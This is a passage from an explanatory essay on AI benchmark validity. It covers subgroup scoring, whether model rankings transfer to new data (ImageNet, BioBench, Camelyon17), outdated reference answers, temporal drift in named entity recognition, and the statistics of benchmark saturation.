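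There is some evidence against widespread manipulation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks on which leading AI companies had publicly reported scores with ten on which they had not. If companies had optimized for the benchmarks they reported, or published only flattering scores, models should have looked more capable on those nine. The analysis found no statistically significant evidence of this, though with only 19 benchmarks it could have missed a modest effect. Mismatches can also persist without manipulation, and the comparison could not detect a weakness common to both sets. If none of the 19 benchmarks included children's speech, for instance, a model could look equally capable on both sets even if children couldn't use it.

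### Remedies and their gaps

The simplest remedy is to publish separate scores for different groups. Paullada and colleagues report that researchers concerned with fairness have called for this alongside the usual overall score. It would show System 1's 40% for children, and would take little extra work because the test already contains the recordings. Some form of breakdown is already common. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 363 articles gave scores for subsets of the data and 91 did not. But the subsets have to be the ones that matter to users. Separate scores for easy and hard commands, for example, might not reveal that a system performs poorly on children's speech.

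Small groups also give imprecise scores. With only 20 commands from children, a score of 40% has a margin of sampling error of about 21 points. Twenty commands are enough to tell System 1 from System 2, but not to tell a system that understands 80% of children's commands from one that understands 90%. System 1 also remains in first place if the leaderboard still ranks systems by their overall average.

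Ranking systems by their worst-group score, which is their result for the group they handle worst, would change that. System 1 would score 40% and System 2 would score 90%. Developers could no longer make up for failures with children by improving results for adults. However, this method ignores how common each group is. A third system that scored 99% for adults and 89% for children would rank below System 2, although it would do better in any household where children gave fewer than 85% of the commands.

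The worst-group score can also be low by chance, especially when there are many small groups. If a system understands 90% of commands from each of 20 groups, and the test has 20 commands per group, the chance that it scores 80% or lower for at least one group is about 94%. A benchmark that ranks systems by this score therefore needs many more items from its rare groups, even if that makes the overall mix less like real use.

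Another remedy is to require developers to state what their benchmark is for. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 criteria for assessing benchmarks, including whether the developers describe intended uses and explain how people should and should not interpret the scores. A statement that the voice assistant test covers adult speakers would give buyers and reviewers grounds to reject claims about children. Only this remedy can help with a group missing from the test, since there is no score for that group to publish. But a statement doesn't change the ranking, and the data may not fit even the stated use. Reuel and colleagues warn that meeting their criteria does not establish that a benchmark suits a particular application.

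They also point out that companies choose which benchmarks to report and don't have to explain their choice. MMLU received the lowest rating of the 24 benchmarks they assessed, but developers had been publishing MMLU scores beside those from the much better rated GPQA without mentioning the difference in quality. Legal reporting requirements, conditions in government contracts or publication of results by independent bodies would make it harder for companies to leave out an embarrassing score.

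Mandatory reporting would still depend on choosing the right benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. A company could therefore comply with a duty to report on bias by publishing a score that may mainly reflect reasoning.

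### Does a common test need one number?

Defenders of the overall average usually argue that a common test needs one simple number. Without it, a leaderboard has no obvious order, and every company can advertise the group on which its system does best, so the makers of System 1 and System 2 could both claim first place. Practitioners want simplicity too. A data scientist told van der Maden and colleagues that her team had chosen the F1 score because it was "the easiest way to have one number", which people could use without necessarily knowing what an F1 score was. One of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees rarely gives a single figure, because improving one result often worsens another, and said that this "drives a lot of the developers nuts".

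This is a good reason to agree on a scoring rule in advance, but not to let the number of recordings from each group determine the weights. Giving adults and children equal weight would also produce one number per system, 67.5% for System 1 and 91.5% for System 2, though these scores would mislead a company whose customers are all adults. A benchmark's owners can keep one headline number, state the weights behind it and publish the group scores next to it. Buyers can then apply their own weights, and often a rough estimate will do. For example, to choose between these two systems, they only need to know whether children will give more than about 4% of the commands.

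## Testing whether rankings hold on other data

A company that only needs to choose between transcription systems can use a benchmark that gets every error rate wrong, as long as the benchmark's top system is also the best on the company's own recordings. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, bases his defence of benchmarks on this point in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts the usual criticisms, including that models exploit quirks of the test data and that results often fail to carry over to the real world. Accuracy figures "don't replicate from one dataset to the other", he writes, even when the datasets are similar. But he says rankings replicate surprisingly well, which he thinks is why a flawed benchmark like ImageNet could support improvements for nearly a decade.

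Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step from one image benchmark to other image classification problems an extrapolation, which needs its own evidence. There is now a lot of evidence on whether rankings hold on other data, but it is mixed.

### Rebuilding ImageNet and building its opposite

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, hired workers on a crowdsourcing site as ImageNet's creators had done, and gave them the original instructions. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes.

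Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, which was equivalent to losing about five years of progress, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But a model's old accuracy predicted its new accuracy very well. For ImageNet, in percent, the relationship was roughly

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2.$$

A model that scored 80% on the old images would score about 68.6% on the new ones, and a model that scored 70% would score about 57.5%. Because the line slopes upwards, models can change places only if they depart from it. A few models did change places, mostly ones with nearly equal scores. The model that came first on the old images, with 82.9%, came third on the new ones, and the model that came fourth, with 82.5%, came first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images after rounding, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so their change in order could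 easily be due to chance.

The slope also helps to explain the drop. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test images came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. Researchers had tuned their models on the old images for years, but if later models had improved only on those images, their gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from the pool they had collected, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

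A rebuilt test set is a small change, because it has the same classes and its photographs come from the same website. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried a much larger change in *ImageNot*, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They introduced a dataset of the same name that matches ImageNet in size but differs from it in almost everything else. It has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, and none of the classes occurs in ImageNet. Software chose the images from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images, by comparing the captions with dictionary definitions of the classes. Nobody checked the labels, and as a result many are wrong. Salaudeen and Hardt trained a program to tell the two datasets apart, and it was right 97% of the time.

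They then trained nine well-known architectures, or neural network designs, from scratch on ImageNot. The best reached about 60% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but all nine ranked in the same order on both datasets. The relative improvements were also similar. On each dataset, the best architecture was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet, the 2012 design that started the boom in neural networks for images. Salaudeen and Hardt knew which order they were hoping to find, so they fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every architecture the same budget.

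The nine architectures are very unlikely to have ranked in the same order on both datasets by luck, but they span about a decade of progress, so several of the gaps between them are large. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same architectures on CIFAR-10, most of the best ones were too close to separate. The experiment also compares architectures that were trained from scratch on each dataset before being tested on it. This is useful to a hospital choosing an architecture for a transcription system it will train itself, but one buying finished software needs to know whether the order holds when nobody retrains the systems.

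### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on held-out data from its training source $P$ against its accuracy on a new source $Q$. Existing theory gave little reason to expect a pattern, because it limited how much a model's accuracy could change with the data but allowed the models to rank in any order within those limits.

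In most comparisons, the points fell close to a line,

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_Q(f)\big) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_P(f)\big) + b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If $a$ is positive, a model that is better on $P$ will tend to be better on $Q$, however much accuracy falls overall. The usual measure of fit, $R^2$, is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. It was 0.996 for ImageNet and its rebuilt test set. For satellite images from later years it was 0.984, even though the researchers scored each model on the region where it did worst.

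Camera traps are closer to the wildlife reserve's problem. The linear fit between accuracy at familiar cameras and accuracy at cameras in new places had an $R^2$ of 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet, but 0.536 for those trained only on camera-trap pictures. The two groups also followed different lines, so two models with equal accuracy at familiar cameras could differ at new ones, depending on whether they had been pretrained on ImageNet.

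The study also reports clear exceptions. In Camelyon17, models have to detect tumours in images of breast tissue from several hospitals, which stain and photograph tissue differently. Models that were 95% accurate at the hospitals they were trained on ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at a new one. A buyer who looked only at the benchmark could not tell which of these models would work at the new hospital.

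Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that rankings can even reverse. They took ten networks that other researchers had trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, from different random starting points and for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, the versions with higher accuracy at familiar hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. The pattern was much clearer when they used a training method that pushes models to rely on different features of the images. They also saw inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets with ordinary training methods.

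Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the inverse pattern because they compared models that behave alike. Even quite different architectures tend to make similar mistakes. Training length also mattered. The pattern disappeared when the researchers plotted all ten networks on one graph and included only the models trained for ten passes through the data.

Both sides can be right, because they compared different sets of models. When models range from poor to excellent, those that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on new data too. Among close variants of one good model, small gains in accuracy on familiar data may come from patterns that reduce accuracy on other data. A benchmark is therefore more useful to a buyer choosing between products of clearly different quality than to a developer deciding which version of a product to release, because it may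 rank the wrong version highest.

### What makes an order reverse

The usual explanation for a reversal is that models rely on a shortcut that works on the benchmark but not on other data, like the hospital markers in chest X-rays. The more a model relies on the shortcut, the higher it scores on the benchmark and the lower it scores elsewhere.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with coloured handwritten digits. Colour was a better clue to the right answer in the training data than in the new test data. Models with higher accuracy on data from the training source also did better on the new data when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. Even with many wrong labels, the relationship stayed positive if the researchers stopped training before the models had fitted those labels.

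This qualifies Salaudeen and Hardt's conclusion that clean labels may not be necessary for measuring progress. ImageNot has many wrong labels, but its training and test images come from the same source, so a clue that works in training also works in the test. The digits experiment combined wrong labels with a clue that became less reliable. A benchmark builder who tolerates wrong labels should therefore still check for clues that may fail on other data.

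Shortcuts can also bend the line relating benchmark accuracy to accuracy on other data, without reversing it everywhere. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped relationship between accuracy on different parts of the data when a misleading clue is present. Such a bend affects a method for estimating accuracy on new data without right answers. The user measures how often pairs of models agree on the benchmark and how often they agree on the new inputs. When accuracy follows a line, agreement follows a line with the same slope and intercept, so the user can use it to estimate accuracy on the new data. With a misleading clue, the agreement curve lies above the accuracy curve and the estimates are too high. The user can see the bend without right answers, though, and it is a reason to label some examples.

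### Images from outside the web

Many uses of image recognition involve pictures that look nothing like web photographs. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, chose six image datasets built for practical purposes. They took 19 models trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and trained each further on every dataset, searching extensively for the best settings.

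Across all the models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally seemed to do better on the practical tasks too, but much of this trend depended on the weakest models. The table covers only the models above 70% on ImageNet. Its last column uses the fitted slope to give the gain, on a scale from 0 to 100, associated with ten extra points of ImageNet accuracy.

| Practical task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per ten ImageNet points |
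|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Diabetic eye damage | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins in human cells | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Land use from satellites | 0.05 | 0.0 |

A flat trend would be harmless if the models had already reached the best possible score, so Fang and colleagues looked at public competitions on the same data. The winning entry for diabetic eye damage scored 0.936 on the competition's measure of agreement with clinicians, while their own improved models scored about 0.89 to 0.90. The models could therefore still improve, but switching to an architecture that scored higher on ImageNet did not help. Altering the colours and shapes of the training images added about 0.03 by itself.

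An earlier study found that ImageNet accuracy predicted results well on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 had been scraped from the web. They suggest that ImageNet accuracy predicts results well on other web images but less well on images from microscopes or clinics. ImageNot has strange classes and bad labels, but it also consists of web images. For testing whether rankings hold, it may therefore be less different from ImageNet than its design suggests.

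*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three patterns: progress on one problem can carry over fully to another, carry over at first and then level off, or not carry over at all. The paper's example of the third pattern is reading chest X-rays. Pretraining on ImageNet helped models read X-rays, but models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to read them better. The practical tasks in the table look more like cases of levelling off.

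### BioBench

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) compared 46 vision models on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying fungi and recognizing animal behavior in drone footage. Stevens kept each model fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its features. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the ecology scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.55 across all models and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet.

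The fall from 0.55 to 0.42 is less certain than the weak agreement. The 95% confidence interval for the better models, 0.15 to 0.65, contains the whole interval for all 46 models, 0.45 to 0.64. Elsewhere, the paper gives a different pair of figures, a fall from 0.82 to 0.55, without explaining the difference. Some fall is expected because removing the weak models removes the large differences, and chance can more easily reorder the small ones that remain. The same applies to the 70% cut-off in the study by Fang and colleagues. But buyers usually choose among the better models, so weak agreement among those models is still a problem for them.

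*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled the same images using new human judgements and found a similar weakening in the relationship. Accuracy on the new labels closely followed accuracy on the original labels for the weaker half of the models, but less closely for the better half.

Stevens uses the rank correlations to estimate the chance that the model with the higher ImageNet score is worse on ecology. His formula, $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\rho)$, gives about 22% for all models and 30% for the better ones. But that formula is exact for a different measure, Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models are ranked in the same order. If the scores have roughly a joint normal distribution, his correlations imply about 31% and 36%. So the problem is probably somewhat worse than he reports, at least with fixed features. Further training on each task might change the order again.

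### When no mix of inputs can change the order

The cases above concern new kinds of data. A simpler case is a customer who has the same kinds of input as the benchmark, but in different proportions. Let $r_k(f)$ and $r_k(g)$ be the error rates of two systems on inputs of kind $k$, and let $d_k = r_k(g) - r_k(f)$ be the lead of $f$ over $g$ on that kind. For a customer whose inputs have shares $q_k$, the overall lead of $f$ is

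$$R_Q(g) - R_Q(f) = \sum_k q_k d_k.$$

If $f$ is at least as good as $g$ on every kind of input, no $d_k$ is negative, so the sum can't be negative. If $g$ is better on one kind, a customer who has only that kind of input should choose $g$. The order therefore holds under every mix if and only if one system is at least as good as the other on every kind, a condition called dominance.

Cohere's figures for speech recognition show both situations. Cohere Transcribe made fewer errors than Whisper Large v3 on clean audiobooks, meetings and earnings calls, so no mix of those three would put Whisper ahead. Against Zoom Scribe v1, it was 1.88 points better on meetings but 1.31 points worse on earnings calls. A firm that records only meetings and earnings calls should prefer Zoom's system once the calls make up more than

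$$\frac{1.88}{1.88 + 1.31} \approx 59\%$$

of the words, assuming that its recordings are like the benchmark's.

Dominance is a strict requirement, and most customers don't need the ranking to hold for every possible mix. Suppose moving a share $\delta$ of the inputs from some kinds to others turns the benchmark's mix into the customer's. The overall lead can then change by at most $\delta(d_{\max} - d_{\min})$, where $d_{\max}$ and $d_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest leads on any kind. If $f$ leads by 1 point overall, and its leads on individual kinds range from $-4$ to $+6$, it stays ahead as long as $\delta$ is below 10%. For the two voice assistants, the same rule gives the threshold of about 4% of commands from children.

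The argument assumes that each system is as accurate on a given kind of input in use as it is in the benchmark. That assumption failed badly in the SQuAD experiment, where accuracy on the same types of question dropped when the passages came from product reviews. A system that wins on every kind of input in the benchmark may also lose on kinds that the benchmark lacks. If there are few test items of each kind, chance alone may make a system appear to win on every kind, or hide the fact that it does.

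In the extreme case, each input is its own kind, and one system dominates another if it gets right everything the other gets right. This is close to an explanation of accuracy on the line that Teney and colleagues attribute to Mania and Sra. In that explanation, the line appears when inputs are about as likely in the new data as in the old and a weaker model rarely gets right what a stronger one gets wrong. The second condition holds for models that make similar mistakes but not for models that rely on different clues.

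### Why some orders held

BioBench is good for checking dominance because Stevens publishes separate scores for each task. The table gives the best model from each of four families. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Model | ImageNet | Fungi | Herbarium plants | Camera traps | Web videos of mammals | Mean of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 88.9 | 39.0 | 65.2 | 29.3 | 73.9 | 43.5 |
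| DINOv2 | 86.7 | 34.2 | 64.3 | 30.5 | 57.1 | 41.7 |
| CLIP | 83.9 | 27.7 | 53.6 | 23.2 | 62.8 | 36.7 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 80.0 | 51.0 | 73.1 | 24.7 | 46.4 | 41.7 |

SigLIP 2 beats CLIP on ImageNet and on all nine ecology tasks, so an ecologist choosing between the two can rely on their ImageNet order for any of those tasks. SigLIP 2 also has a higher mean than DINOv2, but beats it on only four of the nine tasks. BioCLIP 2, a specialist model for biology, ranks last of the four models on ImageNet but first on fungi and plants.

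These differences suggest one reason why rankings hold. In the studies by Recht and colleagues and by Salaudeen and Hardt, the models in each comparison had mostly learned from the same images, so they differed mainly in how well they learned. BioBench compares models with different training data and goals. Some have learned more about organisms and others more about the variety of images on the web, and the second kind of knowledge helps more on ImageNet. The camera-trap result in *Accuracy on the Line* fits this explanation, since models with and without ImageNet training followed separate lines.

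But shared training data isn't enough for rankings to hold. All the models that Fang and colleagues tested had learned from ImageNet, yet their ImageNet ranking was little guide to how they ranked on images of cassava leaves or damaged eyes. These images were of a different kind, and the features that make one good ImageNet model slightly better than another may no longer have been useful. In Camelyon17, the images were all tissue slides, but models could rely on staining that differed between hospitals.

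The size of the gaps between models' scores also matters. Most of the clean results include models that are 20 or 30 points apart, and a ranking that correctly places AlexNet last does little to help someone choose between the top two. A ranking is most trustworthy when the gap is large, the competitors have had similar training, and the new inputs resemble the old ones in the features the models use. Outsiders can easily check the gap, but they often know little about the training, especially for commercial language models.

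### Unequal preparation

In the ImageNet era, competitors trained on the same images, which the benchmark supplied. Language models, however, have had unequal amounts of practice at the types of task they are tested on. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt compares this to an exam in which a worse student has crammed more.

As a simplified picture, suppose that a model's score is the sum of its general ability $a$ and its preparation for this type of test $b$. The difference between two models is then

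$$s_f - s_g = (a_f - a_g) + (b_f - b_g).$$

If the two models are equally prepared, the second bracket is zero and the better model scores higher. The worse model scores higher if its advantage in preparation is larger than its disadvantage in ability. A new dataset changes the second bracket, because practice with multiple-choice questions may not help a model answer a customer's emails. The ranking can therefore change even if both models' general ability stays the same.

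Hardt's remedy is the train-before-test method, which trains every model on the same data before testing it. An unprepared model should gain more from this training than a well-prepared one. For example, suppose model A scores 70 and model B scores 74. After training on the same questions, A scores 80 and B scores 76. B scored higher at first because it was better prepared, although A had more potential.

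A company that plans to train a model further on its own documents needs to know which model has more potential. If it will use the model as delivered, existing preparation is an advantage as long as it suits the company's work. The company would then do better to test the unchanged models on its own tasks than to equalize their preparation for someone else's benchmark. Equalizing preparation also requires the ability to train each model.

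Language model rankings still carry some information when models are unequally prepared for the tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and tried to predict the rest. Two numbers per model were enough to recover scores they had hidden, with a median error of 4.6 points. The main number is a general measure of capability, and every benchmark contributes to it in the same direction. The second separates models by area, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other. They note that other researchers have linked this second number to task preparation.

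This is good evidence that broad differences between models persist across benchmarks. Allowing a margin of five points in the true scores, the predictions put 92.1% of pairs of models in the right order. But the models range from 1 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, so many of the pairs are easy to order. A typical error of 4.6 points is large enough to reverse the order of models with similar scores. About four fifths of the scores also came from the companies that made the models. Agreement between benchmarks can't show that they reflect performance in real work, since they may all leave out the same parts of that work.

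### One ranking from many tasks

Because language models can attempt almost any task, their benchmarks often combine results from many tasks into one ranking. Hardt likens this to an election in which each task is a voter who ranks the models. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine such rankings, have shown that no method is perfect. Hardt says that more varied tasks make a benchmark's ranking more sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding a few weak models.

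An invented example with three tasks shows how that can happen. Models A and B are the only entrants, and the benchmark orders them by average rank. A comes first on the first two tasks and second on the third, so its average is 1.33. B's average is 1.67, so A wins. Then C and D enter. Both lose to A and B on the first two tasks but beat A on the third.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
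|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and neither newcomer is a serious contender. If A had beaten B on every task, no newcomer could have reversed their order, because A would have kept the better rank each time. Such a result is less likely when the tasks are varied.

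Average scores avoid this problem because adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. But they depend on which tasks the benchmark includes. On BioBench, SigLIP 2's lead over DINOv2 comes entirely from the mammal video task, the only one of the nine with material scraped from the web. Without that task, the two models tie at 39.8, and BioCLIP 2 moves into first place with 41.2.

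## Judging whether an old benchmark can still compare systems

A benchmark that once ranked systems well can stop doing so even if nobody changes its data. Facts change, so some reference answers become wrong. People start sending inputs unlike those in the test. Systems improve until they all score close to the maximum. Test items leak into training data, which lets systems answer from memory. Each of these problems needs its own repair. For example, correcting the answers doesn't fix a leak, and a larger test set doesn't help if its text is thirty years old.

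### Answers that have become wrong

SelfAware, a question-answering benchmark from 2023, gives China as the most populous country. The right answer is now India, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in five popular benchmarks of factual knowledge. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, whose answers can change, and a search program to find the current answers online in July 2025.

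| Benchmark | Year | Time-sensitive questions, % of benchmark | Outdated answers, % of time-sensitive questions | Outdated answers, % of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2 | 37.1 | 0.8 |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8 | 63.8 | 8.8 |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2 | 24.2 | 2.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6 | 36.9 | 7.2 |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2 | 28.3 | 3.2 |

The last column, the product of the two before it, shows that over 90% of the answers in every benchmark are still current. But outdated answers lower some models' scores more than others. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o-mini lost marks for giving the current answer to 23.1% of the time-sensitive questions, compared with 8.1% for Llama-3-8B. Over the whole benchmark, that is about 4.5 points against 1.6, which puts GPT-4o-mini at a disadvantage of about 3 points for being better informed. A model can also gain marks by repeating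 outdated facts.

These percentages are probably too high. People who checked 105 of the search results judged about 90% of them accurate, so some of the "current" answers are wrong. The BoolQ figure looks especially doubtful because the questions are yes-or-no. Tossing a coin would match about half the reference answers, yet the search program disagreed with 64% of them. Jiang and colleagues point to BoolQ's age, but TriviaQA is two years older and has a much lower rate.

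BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, and models given the passage shifted towards the outdated answers. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a harm, which it is if the benchmark is supposed to test knowledge of the world. But if the task is to answer from the passage, the old answer is still correct. Evaluators therefore have to check the task description before deciding that an answer is out of date.

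Outdated answers are the easiest of the four problems to fix, because the questions remain usable. The benchmark's owners can correct the answers, remove questions whose answers keep changing, or add a date to each question.

### Name recognition on news from 1996 and 2020

Correcting a benchmark's answers is not enough if the inputs have changed. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (Liu and Ritter, 2022) studied CoNLL-2003, a benchmark for named entity recognition that researchers had used for almost 20 years. In this task, a system finds the names in a text and labels them as people, organizations, locations or other. The benchmark's test set consists of Reuters news stories from December 1996.

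Liu and Ritter built a second test set of about the same length from Reuters stories published between 5 and 7 December 2020. They labelled it themselves, mixing in old stories to check that they were following the original conventions. Their labels for the old stories closely matched the original ones, with an F1 score of 95.46 out of 100. They then trained more than 20 systems on the old training data and tested them on both test sets. The table gives the F1 scores of six of them.

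| System | 1996 news | 2020 news |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 91.00 | 72.57 |
| Flair | 92.46 | 87.31 |
| Pooled Flair | 93.15 | 88.82 |
| BERT-Large | 91.77 | 89.93 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 92.71 | 93.30 |
| LUKE | 94.25 | 95.29 |

LUKE came first on both test sets, so the old benchmark still identified the best system. It was much less reliable for comparing the lower-ranked systems. Pooled Flair was slightly ahead of RoBERTa-Large on the old news but 4.5 points behind on the new. The gap between BiLSTM-CRF and BERT-Large grew from less than a point on the old news to 17 points on the new.

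One possible explanation is overfitting to the test set. Researchers who spend two decades keeping whatever scores well on the same stories may end up with systems that suit only those stories. Liu and Ritter tested this in two ways. First, they fitted a line to the scores, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. Each extra point on the old test came with about 2.7 extra points on the new one, so they again found no sign of overfitting.

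Liu and Ritter also shuffled the articles of the original collection into new training and test sets. A system overfitted to the old test stories should do worse on other stories from the same source and period, but most systems did slightly better. BiLSTM-CRF, for instance, scored 93.30 on the reshuffled test. They had the resources for only one reshuffle, which may have produced an easy test set, but an easy test set could hardly explain why the same system scored 72.57 on the news from 2020.

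Liu and Ritter then looked for evidence that the passage of time was responsible, an effect called temporal drift. Most of these systems are trained on a large body of unlabelled text before they are trained on labelled names. For Flair and ELMo, another system in the study, that text was news mostly from 2007 to 2011. Liu and Ritter retrained them on news from 2016 to 2019. ELMo's score on the 2020 stories rose from 87.08 to 90.79, while its score on the 1996 stories fell slightly, from 92.36 to 92.11. Flair's score on the 2020 stories rose from 87.31 to 88.46. However, the newer text also came from a different collection, so its date was not the only difference.

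Liu and Ritter gave copies of a smaller RoBERTa model extra training on equal amounts of news from the same source, using a different year's news for each copy. More recent news tended to help more on the 2020 stories, but the difference was small. The copy given news from 2007 scored 92.85 and the one given news from 2019 scored 93.25. The original model had already learned from recent text, so even the copy given 2007 news had seen text from later years. Drift also doesn't explain all the differences between systems, since Liu and Ritter found that larger models, newer designs and more labelled training data helped too.

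Both test sets came from Reuters, so the study shows the effect of time on only one kind of text. Someone who wants to find names in social media posts faces a further mismatch. Even with old training data, RoBERTa-Large and LUKE did slightly better on the new stories than on the old ones. For name recognition, therefore, replacing the test data was more urgent than replacing the training data.

### Too close to the ceiling to separate

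Suppose system A gets 98.0% of 1,000 items right and system B gets 98.5%, a lead of five items. Whether five items mean anything depends on the standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between test sets drawn from the same source. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for two results treated as independent. Here it comes to

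$$\sqrt{\frac{0.980 \times 0.020}{1000} + \frac{0.985 \times 0.015}{1000}} \approx 0.0059,$$

or about 0.6 percentage points. The gap of 0.5 points is smaller than its own standard error. The 95% confidence interval for B's true lead runs from about −0.6 to +1.6 points, so A may well be the better system. For a gap of 0.5 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance, the benchmark would need about 5,300 items.

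However, the two results aren't independent, because both systems answered the same items and probably found many of the same ones hard. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the items on which the systems differ. If A alone is right on $a$ items and B alone is right on $b$ items, out of $n$, the standard error of the gap is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a + b - \frac{(b-a)^2}{n}}.$$

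A makes 20 errors and B makes 15, and the result depends on how many of these they share.

| Items both get wrong | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Standard error, in points | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 0.59 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 5 | 0 | 0.22 | 2.2 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general because it gives a more powerful test without extra items. It needs only each system's result on every item, but leaderboards often leave these results out.

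Even with pairing, this benchmark can't reliably separate the two systems. In the last row, the gap is more than twice its standard error, which would normally count as significant, but that test is a poor approximation when the systems differ on only five items. If each of those five were equally likely to go either way, one system or the other would win all of them about 6% of the time. Five wrong reference answers could also account for B's whole lead.

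Real standard errors are often larger than the simple formula gives. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Questions about the same passage aren't independent, and accounting for this tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

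### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, also require the scores to be close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. They call a benchmark stagnated if the best systems are tied well below that level, since it might still separate a better generation of systems.

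They measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks for language models. For each one they took the five best models and compared the gap between the first score, $s_1$, and the fifth, $s_5$, with its standard error:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right].$$

$S$ is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, $S$ was at least 0.7, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

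That count depends heavily on how they calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of items so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results, which means a test with 1,000 items counts as if it had about 32. Suppose the first model scores 90% and the fifth 85% on such a test. The ordinary standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points, so the gap is very clear. With their method, the standard error is about 8.3 points and $S$ is 0.7, on the border of high saturation. When they used the full number of items instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, but the order from least to most saturated changed much less. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

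$S$ also doesn't measure whether scores are near a ceiling. Five models tied at 40% would get the same high value as five models tied at 99%, so some of the 29 may have stagnated below the ceiling.

Akhtar and colleagues looked for features that might protect a benchmark from saturation. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test set private made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, partly because more items mean a smaller standard error in the formula. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those under two years old and 54.5% among those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant.

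A sound benchmark can saturate because systems have mastered the task as the benchmark represents it, as with the handwritten digits of MNIST. But models can also stop improving on a benchmark because its remaining items are defective.

### Leaked items and the retirement of SWE-bench Verified

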